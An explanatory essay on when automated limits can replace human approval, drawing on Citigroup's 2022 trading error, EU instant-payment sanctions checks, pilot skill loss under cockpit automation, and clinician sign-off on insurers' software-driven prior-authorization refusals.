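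At 8:56 a pop-up box listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, 65 of them were hard blocks, which a trader couldn't override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all without reading to the end of the list. The only warning about the order's total value was that the system couldn't calculate it. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final box showing that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion.

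| What happened to the orders | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader entered them by mistake | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled them before trading | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them after trading began | $163 billion |
| They could still trade when the trader cancelled everything | $24.6 billion |
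| Citigroup actually sold the shares | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped most of Citigroup's mistaken order. An algorithm also divided the sales into small pieces and spread them over the day, which gave people time to notice the error. Even so, Citigroup sold about 24 times as much as the trader had intended and lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes.

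Two teams should have caught the mistake. The first had handed its monitoring to another desk at 8:48 because staff were on leave. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and didn't act on them. Its staff phoned colleagues and read the news to find out why the market was falling, without realising that Citigroup was involved. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team sent an email at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

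The trader, who unlike the monitoring teams knew what the desk's overall position should have been, found the error first. At 9:07 the trader checked the position, expecting it to be about $1.1 billion above zero, and saw that it was $800 million below zero and falling. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10.

Citigroup's London desk lacked the most important control, a hard block on the total value of a basket of shares. The New York desk had had one since 2013, and its later limit of $4 billion would have cancelled the whole order. The London desk's block on individual stocks was set at $2 billion, far too high to be effective. Citigroup also had a control that suspended trading in a stock when its price moved too far. It raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and didn't review it until after the incident.

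At Citigroup, the trader saw the warnings and the total and approved the order anyway, and staff at the monitoring desks also failed. At Knight, people could have prevented or limited the damage, but nobody checked the servers, read the emails or disconnected SMARS in time. Both firms lacked an automatic cap on value that would have prevented most of the damage. More attentive staff would have helped, but a firm shouldn't depend on them when it can set a simple cap.

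The PRA had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018, well before the incident, and internal auditors had found weaknesses too. Citigroup fixed many of them, but it tested its systems one at a time rather than testing the path an order takes through all of them. The two regulators fined the firm a total of about £62 million. The case is mixed evidence for oversight by institutions, because the PRA identified the general problem but didn't get it fixed in time.

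### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, examined firms' controls after Nordic share prices crashed on the morning of Citigroup's mistake. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* links the review to that crash. In July 2025 ESMA said that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but that how they ran them varied and was "not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025).

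The guidance that followed, ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), isn't binding. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, it treats hard blocks as mandatory and also strongly recommends soft ones. That ranking is sensible, because one click at Citigroup removed hundreds of soft blocks.

ESMA generally counts a trade as algorithmic if software sets any part of the order, such as its price or timing, even when a person takes part, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*. A firm therefore can't avoid the rules by having someone click "approve". The US personnel office, by contrast, accepts that an official's review can take hiring software out of the high-impact class.

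In the UK, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at ten firms that trade for themselves. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many had placed them so that an order that breached a limit couldn't leave the firm's system. Most of the problems were in the work people do around the software. Some firms hadn't clearly decided who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff understood them poorly. Some yearly self-assessments skipped parts of the standard. At some firms, a few people had to investigate a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse.

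The FCA disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it asked two of the ten firms for formal attestations to make sure they made progress. Ten firms are too few to represent the industry, but the findings suggest that firms are better at building automatic limits than at keeping people informed enough to question those limits.

### Ten-second payments

Instant payments present a different problem because a bank has to know whether the payer or payee is under sanctions, which is harder to establish than the size of the payment. Banks used to check both against a sanctions list each time money moved. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) explains that this stopped working because the software flagged a very high number of payments, the large majority of them harmless. Staff couldn't check the flagged payments within the time limit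 for instant payments, so banks rejected them, including legitimate ones that an analyst would have cleared given more time.

The regulation deals with this by changing when banks check their customers. A bank must compare its customers with the EU's list of people and organisations under asset freezes at least once a day, and immediately whenever the list changes. It must not repeat this check during an instant transfer. Each bank has already checked its own customer, so the money can move at once.

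Suppose a plumber has the same name as someone on the list and receives 40 payments a month. Checking each payment could produce 40 false alerts, each with a ten-second deadline, whereas checking the customer produces one alert, which the plumber's bank can settle by looking at a date of birth and an address. An employee can spend an hour on it, and the bank can record the answer for the next day's check. People still review the doubtful cases, but outside the transaction, with fewer cases and far more time.

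When both banks screened both parties, one could catch a sanctioned person whom the other had missed. Under this arrangement, a bank that overlooks such a customer may let through all of that customer's instant payments. To keep banks careful, the regulation requires the maximum fine for a company to be at least 10% of its annual turnover. The change applies only to the EU's own asset freezes and bans on providing funds. Banks must still follow money-laundering law and may screen payments for other kinds of sanctions.

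Fraud is harder to deal with in advance. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number and warn the payer if it doesn't. The payer can ignore the warning, as with Citigroup's soft blocks, and a bank that checked properly isn't liable if the money goes to the wrong account. The human in the loop is therefore the customer, who may be in a hurry or on the phone with a fraudster.

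Customers can also ask for a limit on how much they can send per payment or per day, and the bank must refuse anything above it. This protects people better than a warning, but they can change the limit at any time, so a fraudster could persuade a victim to raise it.

Banks must report each year what share of payments they rejected because of sanctions, starting with figures from October 2022. The European Commission must evaluate by October 2028 whether daily checks prevent needless rejections. A comparison should start in January 2025, when the daily checks became compulsory, because the October 2025 deadline brought in both name checks and many new instant payments. The reports won't show whether fraud has risen or fallen, or how many sanctioned people banks missed. A bank could reject fewer payments because its checks had improved or because it was missing more of the people it should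 stop.

### When a limit can replace approval

A preset limit can replace a person's approval when someone can describe the harmful action in advance in terms that software can measure. An order for $444 billion of shares is a mistake whatever the trader intended, and a customer is either on a sanctions list or not, even if it takes some work to find out. In such cases, people can decide what to block beforehand, when they have time to think and consult each other, and the software doesn't need to judge the particular trade or payment.

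Limits can miss market manipulation, because a dishonest trader can use orders of ordinary size and price. Under the EU's trading standard, software therefore looks for suspicious patterns and raises alerts by the next trading day, and staff investigate them. Scams can also pass automated checks. If a fraudster persuades someone to pay €900 for a flat that doesn't exist, the payment looks like rent, and the name may match the account. A limit can cap the loss but can't identify the scam.

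Even a measurable limit works only if it applies at the last step before the action takes effect, which Knight's controls did not. The person it restrains shouldn't be able to override it alone. Someone also has to review the limit regularly, or a temporary change made during a pandemic may still be in force two years later.

Strict limits can also do harm by blocking legitimate actions. A bank can usually put up with a delayed trade, and a customer whose instant payment fails can try an ordinary transfer, so the harm is small in both cases. Strict limits would be much more dangerous in a hospital, as the warfarin trial showed.

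This evidence supports automatic stops over human ones wherever harm builds up within seconds. It also gives some support to slowing automation down, since Citigroup's algorithm reduced its losses by spreading the sales over the day. But slowing a system enough for someone to react is very different from slowing it until someone can approve every order. People are still needed for harms that nobody thought to set a limit for. A kill switch helps with those, in both trading software and AI agents, but someone has to notice the problem first, and the switch can't undo completed trades.

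## Do people keep the skill to take over? Automation in the cockpit

When an airliner's automation fails or does something unexpected in flight, a pilot must take over, sometimes within seconds. The crew can't switch the plane off and work out later what went wrong, as a firm can with its trading software. Regulators count on pilots to take over, but they have also approved, and in some cases required, automation that now does most of the flying, so pilots get little practice at flying the plane themselves.

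### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of this problem is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants but took some examples from the cockpit. She observed that designers often regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them. The operators still have to do whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which usually includes dealing with breakdowns.

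Taking over requires several things that automation wears away.

| What the person needs | What happens when a machine does the work |
|---|---|
| Manual skill | It fades without use, especially the timing. An operator who once made a few smooth adjustments now overcorrects, and can't tell whether the fault lies in the plant or in their own handling |
| Knowledge of how the system behaves | People build it by acting and seeing the result, and struggle to recall it if they seldom use it |
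| A picture of the current situation | It takes time to form. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing |
| Attention | Even highly motivated people can't watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour |

An emergency makes these problems worse, because the usual actions may not work. Bainbridge argued that the person who takes over should therefore be more skilled and less busy than average, while automation tends to produce the opposite. She also worried that the first supervisors of automated plants still had the skill from running them by hand, but their successors would never have had it.

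Some obvious remedies don't help much. An alarm can replace a person's attention, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can copy down figures without taking them in. A machine can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, and the operator then has to take over a situation that is already out of control.

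Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and didn't measure how fast skills fade. She advised letting operators take manual control briefly in every shift or, failing that, having them practise in a simulator. She thought the machine should handle a shutdown if shutting down is simple and cheap. If a failure develops within a few seconds, she argued, only an automatic response is fast enough. If nobody can make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the plant shouldn't exist. She noted that an aircraft in the air can't be shut down, so people or machines must stabilise it.

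She called it "perhaps the final irony" that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely intervene. A later review of three fields that rely heavily on technology, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the machines had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies persisted.

### Rules that call for both

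Aviation regulators require automation most clearly at the heights where airliners cruise. Controllers used to keep aircraft above 29,000 feet at least 2,000 feet apart vertically. Regulators later halved that gap between about 29,000 and 41,000 feet to fit in more traffic and let aircraft fly at more efficient heights. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, describes the arrangement in *Authorization of Aircraft and Operators for Flight in Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum* (2019).

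Under the US rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, an aircraft flying in Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum airspace must have at least one automatic system that can hold its altitude to within 65 feet. If two aircraft 1,000 feet apart each drifted that far towards the other, they would still be 870 feet apart, before allowing for altimeter error. Nobody may fly a civil aircraft in this airspace unless it meets the standard or the FAA authorises an exception, according to Angle of Attack's *Operations Within Airspace Designated as Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum Airspace*.

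This rule covers the equipment an aircraft must carry, not whether pilots must use it. The FAA had no general requirement for pilots to use automation when the US transport department's inspector general audited it. The inspector general's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) notes, however, that airlines themselves required pilots to use the autopilot to meet the regulator's standard of precision for reduced separation.

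The FAA also wants pilots to fly by hand. In January 2013 it sent airlines a safety notice, *Manual Flight Operations*, after an analysis of flight data, incidents and accidents found more manual handling errors. The FAA warned that continuous use of automation could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly. It encouraged airlines to let pilots practise when they weren't busy and outside airspace where aircraft are closely spaced, and to make sure pilots knew when to use the autopilot.

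In a later circular, *Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA goes further and says that pilots must be able to fly by hand at any time, even for an entire flight, without help from automated systems. It advises airlines to encourage pilots to hand-fly whole departures and arrivals at least periodically. The captain should decide when, after considering factors such as weather, traffic and crew fatigue. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

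The circular isn't legally binding, but US regulations do require airlines to train pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand. Pilots must practise recovering from a stall, flying without a reliable airspeed reading, and flying an instrument departure and arrival. The FAA added several of these requirements in 2013 and gave airlines until 2019 to comply.

In principle, pilots can meet both demands by leaving the cruise to the autopilot and keeping their skill by hand-flying parts of the climb and descent. But automation has been spreading into those phases too. By the time of the audit, the FAA had introduced more than 1,550 procedures in which aircraft follow precise, satellite-guided paths. Between 2010 and 2013, seven of the ten busiest US airports significantly increased their use of these procedures for arrivals. The auditors expected pilots' opportunities for hand-flying to keep shrinking.

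### When the crew must obey the machine

In one situation, aviation rules reverse the usual roles: the machine decides what to do and the pilot carries it out. Many aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each will reach its closest point. Above 20,000 feet, it warns the crew about 48 seconds before that point. At 35 seconds, it issues an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have the system, the units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

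On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reconstructs the last minute before they collided.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both crews hear a traffic warning |
| 21:34:49 | The controller in Zurich orders the Tupolev to descend |
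| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew complies |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order, and the Tupolev keeps descending |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

The Tupolev's copilot twice pointed out that the system said "climb". The first time, the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller also told the crew to look for traffic ahead and to their right, although the Boeing was coming from the left. When the Boeing's pilots reported that they were descending on a TCAS instruction, the controller was busy at another screen.

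In the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), German investigators blamed the Swiss air traffic company for tolerating, for years, night shifts in which one controller worked while the other rested. On the night of the accident, the lone controller was moving between two workstations. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision alert and the main telephone line, so a German controller who saw the danger rang three times without getting through.

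The rules had also left the two crews with different priorities. The Tupolev's operations manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. The Boeing's operator followed clearer American guidance to obey TCAS. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control, which a reader could easily take to mean that the controller came first. Both crews descended, as their airlines had taught them to do in response to the instructions they received.

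The case for obeying the machine is that the two aircraft must coordinate. A controller may not know what each unit has told its crew, and the two instructions work as a pair only if both crews follow them. A pilot who uses their own judgement, however good, can steer into an aircraft whose crew is following the system. German investigators quoted by FlightGlobal said the system's design allows no procedure after such an instruction except following it. The UN's aviation agency changed its rules in November 2003 to give TCAS precedence over a controller, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*.

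This is good evidence for removing human discretion when the danger is measurable, there is no time for discussion, and both sides need to act on the same plan. But it doesn't justify removing the pilot. The Boeing's captain had to switch off the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand, and the aircraft took about 14 seconds from the instruction to reach the rate of descent that the system's designers expected within five seconds. One flight can't show how pilots usually respond, but it does show the danger of designing a safety system that relies on a reaction time nobody has checked in practice.

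### How little pilots fly by hand

Senior FAA officials told the auditors that airline pilots use automation for about 90% of flight time, though nobody had done an industry-wide analysis to confirm it. On a two-hour flight, that would leave 12 minutes of manual flying for two pilots to share. Long-haul pilots may get even less practice. If a crew of four makes one take-off and one landing, at least two of the pilots do no manual flying during either.

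The auditors visited nine randomly selected US airlines and found that the FAA's encouragement had produced mixed results. Only two of the nine analysed their flight data to see how much pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of these told pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. This policy looked consistent with the FAA's advice, but the airline's senior managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

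Training didn't make up the difference. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots should spend flying by hand, and one airline encouraged crews to use full automation in the simulator. A pilot who tested others on the FAA's behalf said that most switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid making mistakes while being graded. Pilots can therefore pass the test without showing how well they fly by hand.

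Pilots also need to be good at watching the automation, which is most of what they do. In 1994, American accident investigators reviewed 37 airline accidents and found monitoring errors in 31. Yet only five of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors read specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they didn't know how to assess it, beyond listening for what pilots are supposed to say aloud. The auditors asked the FAA to develop ways to measure monitoring. The FAA agreed to define pilots' monitoring duties but rejected metrics as the basis for training.

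The crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 in San Francisco in July 2013 shows that monitoring and manual skill can fail together. The aircraft hit the ground short of the runway. Investigators found that the crew didn't properly understand the automation, let the speed fall too far because they weren't monitoring it well, and then didn't abandon the landing correctly. More practice at the controls and a better understanding of what the automation was doing would probably both have helped.

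This audit is ten years old. The FAA has since introduced the required manoeuvres and published its 2022 circular, but the circular still leaves most decisions about everyday practice to airlines and captains. The FAA has a reasonable case against quotas, since a pilot short of hours at the end of the month might hand-fly in bad weather to make them up. But an airline can count hand-flying hours without setting a target. Flight recorders already hold the data, and an airline can't know whether its pilots are practising unless it checks.

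### What tests of pilots have found

If Bainbridge was right, pilots who rely on automation should fly worse by hand than they once did. The auditors summarised several attempts to test this.

*Diminishing Skills?*, a 2010 article by Michael Gillen for the Flight Safety Foundation, reports a test of 30 experienced US airline pilots. They flew with only the basic instruments that would remain if the automation failed. They needed a 4 on a five-point scale to meet the FAA's standard, but their average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs.

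These alarming scores don't show that automation caused the problem. Gillen tested the pilots only once, so nobody knows how well they would have flown ten years earlier, and 30 pilots may not represent the profession. The more revealing result may be that 80% of the pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The DOT Office of Inspector General treats this as a sign that pilots overestimate their skill. Another explanation is that much everyday hand-flying is still partly automated. A pilot can hold the controls while the automatic throttle manages the speed and a display shows where to steer, which is different from working out the aircraft's path from basic instruments.

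The best-known study is *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, which Casner and colleagues published with NASA in 2014. According to the auditors, it found that pilots sometimes struggled with the mental side of manual flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising when an instrument had failed. Airlines that only ask pilots to practise steering may therefore be training the wrong skill. A pilot who hand-flies a landing while the computer keeps track of the route practises using the controls but not navigating.

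The FAA later reached a similar conclusion. Its 2022 circular describes a pattern in accident and incident reports of pilots making manual flying errors during unusual events because of weak cognitive skills. It therefore recommends training manual flying and cognitive skills together, for instance by having a pilot fly a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out without automatic throttle, steering guidance or help from the controller.

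Practice also needs to be unpredictable. In a 2013 NASA study, researchers gave pilots emergencies in the familiar, scripted form that airlines often use for training, and then in less predictable conditions, closer to those of a real flight. They concluded that what pilots learn from scripted training may not carry over to unexpected emergencies. A pilot who knows that an engine will fail just after take-off has to remember the procedure, but doesn't have to work out what has happened.

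Bainbridge had expected this difficulty. She pointed out that trainers can't simulate a fault nobody has thought of, so she wanted operators to learn general strategies and practise solving problems with the information they had. Designers make such problems even harder to solve when they leave a system out of the manual, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

So far this evidence conditionally supports redesign. Airlines can apparently maintain pilots' skill if they pay for varied practice and check the results. In 2014 Airbus decided to devote the first simulator session for its new A350 to manual flying, so that pilots would learn how the aircraft handled before they used its automation. Telling pilots to stay proficient without giving them the time or opportunity to practise achieves much less. Those who favour oversight by institutions predicted that skill would fade despite the rules, and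 the auditors' visits suggest that this can happen even in an industry that takes safety seriously.

### Fewer emergencies, weaker skills

The auditors also credited automation with a significant contribution to safety and pointed to the country's impressive safety record. A pilot whose manual skill has declined may still be flying a much safer aircraft, so the decline doesn't mean that airlines should go back to flying by hand.

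Suppose ten of every million flights in older aircraft run into trouble that requires a pilot to take over, and pilots mishandle 5% of these cases. That produces 0.5 accidents per million flights. Automation then reduces these cases to two per million, but pilots have less practice and mishandle 15% of them. Accidents fall to 0.3 per million even though pilots are three times as likely to fail when they have to take over. Passengers would be worse off only if pilots mishandled more than 25% of cases.

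If the airline retrained its pilots to their old standard, accidents would fall further, to 0.1 per million flights. So a lower average accident rate doesn't justify letting pilots lose the skill. But the training would prevent only one accident per five million flights, and an airline with a few hundred thousand flights a year might see no difference for decades. This helps explain Bainbridge's final irony. The benefit of training is hardest to see when the automation is most reliable, so managers who judge training by recent accidents will be tempted to cut it.

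A loss of skill would stop mattering if the machine could handle the remaining emergencies itself. Supporters of removing the human check would rather work towards that than pay to preserve a skill that pilots almost never need. They may be right about some failures. For example, manufacturers' plans for aircraft with one pilot at the controls would probably include an automatic emergency descent if the cabin lost pressure. They are less likely to be right about faults that nobody has anticipated, because designers would have to automate a response to something they hadn't imagined.

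### Two hours alone at the controls

Airlines would rely on automation even more if one pilot flew the cruise while the other slept. While pilots' unions fought this idea, EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to examine it. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines the results of two simulator experiments, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and reviews of earlier research.

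European airlines already let a pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. Under the new plan, one pilot would be alone for two to two and a half hours. That is at least four times as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could pay close attention to a display on which little happens. In one of the simulator experiments, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

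Like the plant operators Bainbridge described, the sleeping pilot would have to take over without knowing what was going on. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes, and during that time the pilot shouldn't take the controls or make decisions. So the pilot who is awake might have to deal with an emergency alone for more than half an hour, and then brief their colleague while still handling it.

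The experiment didn't find that grogginess made crews perform worse. This is little reassurance, because the test was small and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the simulated engine fire began. In the other experiment, most participants found it hard to keep to the waiting period, and several thought it unrealistic to expect a captain to stay out of an emergency.

A second pilot also notices things that a machine would miss.

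- **Illness.** In an older simulation, a colleague took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a pilot was subtly incapacitated. No single instrument can yet detect every form of incapacity, and a pilot who is cruising normally may not touch the controls for long periods, so inactivity proves little.
- **Mistakes.** In one simulated emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected the error only when the second pilot returned and they worked through the decision together.

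Some obstacles are more basic. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average, so many would need one while alone at the controls as the other pilot slept. If the cabin lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot would have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness in which to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask.

The study concluded that nobody could yet demonstrate equal safety, but that conclusion doesn't bind EASA. Rutten and colleagues also couldn't judge how well the systems in development would work, because manufacturers hadn't given them the details. Manufacturers can therefore still argue that better technology would change the answer, but they can hardly expect regulators to give them credit for equipment that independent researchers haven't been able to examine.

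The study also helps supporters of reduced crews by turning a general worry into a list of things to prove. A monitoring system would have to detect a pilot's illness about as quickly and reliably as a colleague does. The pilot's decisions would need a check as good as a second person's. And the aircraft would have to stay under control, with a workload one pilot could manage, until the other pilot was fit to help. Researchers can test these conditions, but the second is very demanding because nobody has yet found a technical substitute for a colleague's cross-check.

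The plan was meant to let airlines use fewer pilots on long flights, but the researchers expected no such savings unless regulators also relaxed the limits on how long pilots may work. Airlines would meanwhile have to pay for new equipment, procedures and training.

EASA has paused its research on single-pilot operations. It had already indicated in January 2025 that the cockpit would have to change first, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* reports that the agency now considers airliners with a single pilot for the whole flight "not foreseeable in the next decade". Airbus responded that flying would continue to need "a well-rested and competent human pilot in command", which leaves open whether there would always be a second pilot.

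## When does a human sign-off count as a decision? Health insurance claims

A doctor who works for a health insurer may only have to sign a refusal that software has prepared, whereas a pilot who takes over from the autopilot has to fly the plane, and the results are soon clear. The doctor's signature looks the same whether the doctor spent 20 minutes on the patient's records or never opened them, so regulators and courts need other ways to tell whether a person really made the decision.

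American health insurers make many of these decisions through prior authorization, in which the insurer must approve a treatment before it will cover it. Insurers say this prevents wasteful or unsafe care, while doctors complain that it delays necessary care. Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, decided nearly 50 million requests in 2023 and refused 3.2 million of them, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Wendell Potter is a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry.

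### Faster answers, and a clinician for each refusal

The pressure to automate comes mainly from deadlines. A 2024 rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, covers Medicare Advantage and several other kinds of government-regulated insurance. Since January 2026, insurers under the rule have had to answer urgent requests for treatment within 72 hours and other requests within seven calendar days (CMS, 2026). From 1 January 2027, they must also run electronic systems that exchange requests and answers with doctors' software. CMS's *Electronic Prior Authorization* also lists an April 2026 proposal that would give insurers 24 hours to answer urgent drug requests and 72 hours to answer other drug requests.

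Many insurers will miss the January deadline. Only one in ten was completely ready, and 17% hadn't started, according to an industry survey in TechTarget's *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (2026).

None of these rules requires AI, and an insurer could meet them with enough staff. But other rules limit what AI may do. A Medicare regulation requires a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise to review any refusal on medical grounds before a Medicare Advantage plan issues it. CMS told plans in 2024 that they may use an algorithm to help make a decision, but must base the decision on the patient's circumstances and not just on data about other patients.

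California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is stricter. It bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, and reserves that decision for a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues. Washington, Texas and Arizona also bar refusals by AI alone, according to Artificer Health's blog post *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*.

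These rules leave approvals to software, which makes the two demands much easier to reconcile. Suppose a careful review takes ten minutes and a reviewer works seven hours a day for 220 days a year. Medicare Advantage plans would need about 5,400 reviewers to examine all 50 million requests, but only about 350 to examine the 3.2 million refusals. In practice the plans would need somewhat more than 350, because clinicians would also review requests that they approved after the software had recommended refusing them.

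Insurers have promised much the same division of labour. In June 2025, 58 of them pledged to give more approvals in real time and to have medical professionals review every refusal made on clinical grounds. The pledge is voluntary, and some insurers chose not to sign its 2026 update (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026, *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process*).

### WISeR pays companies a share of what they save

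Traditional Medicare rarely asked for prior authorization until January 2026, when CMS began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. It covers procedures that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections for back pain, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private technology companies review the requests.

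CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) lets software approve a request by itself but requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. The patient's doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician. Doctors can also treat the patient without submitting a request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

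The companies earn a percentage of the money that Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. For each such request, CMS takes the average past payment for that treatment and reduces it by the percentage of claims that Medicare used to refuse. Suppose the average payment was $2,000, Medicare used to refuse 3% of claims, and the company earns 10% of the savings. The company then earns $194 for a refusal that stands and nothing for an approval, so it loses money when a clinician spends half an hour on a difficult case and approves it.

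According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), CMS believes the companies have no incentive to refuse requests wrongly. CMS takes the payment back if the doctor or patient wins an appeal, audits decisions, and cuts payments to companies with poor quality scores. But these cuts are only 5% to 10%, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing CMS. A company that increased its lasting refusals by more than about 11% would earn more even after the largest cut. CMS can also withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot, which is probably a stronger deterrent than the quality score.

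The pilot began badly. A month before it started, the Ohio company, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until it was. This complied with the clinician rule, which covers only refusals, but meant that nobody was checking for waste. CMS also wrote to the New Jersey company about 459 cases still waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the companies that replied mostly blamed the rushed start. Sixteen hospitals in Washington State said procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved.

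Companies in different states seem to have produced very different results. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that hadn't passed at first (22 of every 38). This suggests that they don't simply sign whatever the software proposes, though some may have had extra documents by then. It also means that most patients who weren't approved at first had to wait for treatment that Medicare would cover after all. In Washington, Virtix Health refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to EFF. CMS wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions".

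The first study of the pilot's effects compared the six states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The gap narrowed after the first three months. Levin-Scherz's *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (2026) reports that use of untargeted treatments didn't change significantly, so the pilot probably caused the drop. The data also included patients outside Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger.

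Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said the researchers couldn't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Clinicians' reviews can't fully answer this either, because some doctors may have stopped proposing these treatments, and clinicians review only the requests that doctors submit. TD Bank had a similar gap, since the payments it didn't monitor produced no alerts.

The pilot's future is uncertain. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that CMS had effectively transferred some decision-making authority to the companies and should have submitted the plan to Congress first. In June a House committee approved a bill that included a ban on funding WISeR, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The government is now funded by a temporary law that expires on 11 December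 2026.

### Cigna and UnitedHealth

Two disputes show how much a formal decision may differ from a real one. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes a Cigna system called PxDx. The system checked the tests and procedures on each claim against a list of those Cigna considered acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. When they didn't match, it passed the claim to a company doctor to refuse. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

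Cigna disputes this account. It says PxDx is a simple way of matching codes, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures. It also says the review happens after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care. But patients may still have to pay the bill.

If Cigna is right that PxDx only matches codes, its doctors had little to judge, and it could have called the refusals automatic, published the list and tested whether it was sound. Instead, Cigna had doctors sign the refusals. A doctor's signature implies that someone considered whether this patient needed this test, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. Patients have sued, and Cigna was still fighting the case in September 2026.

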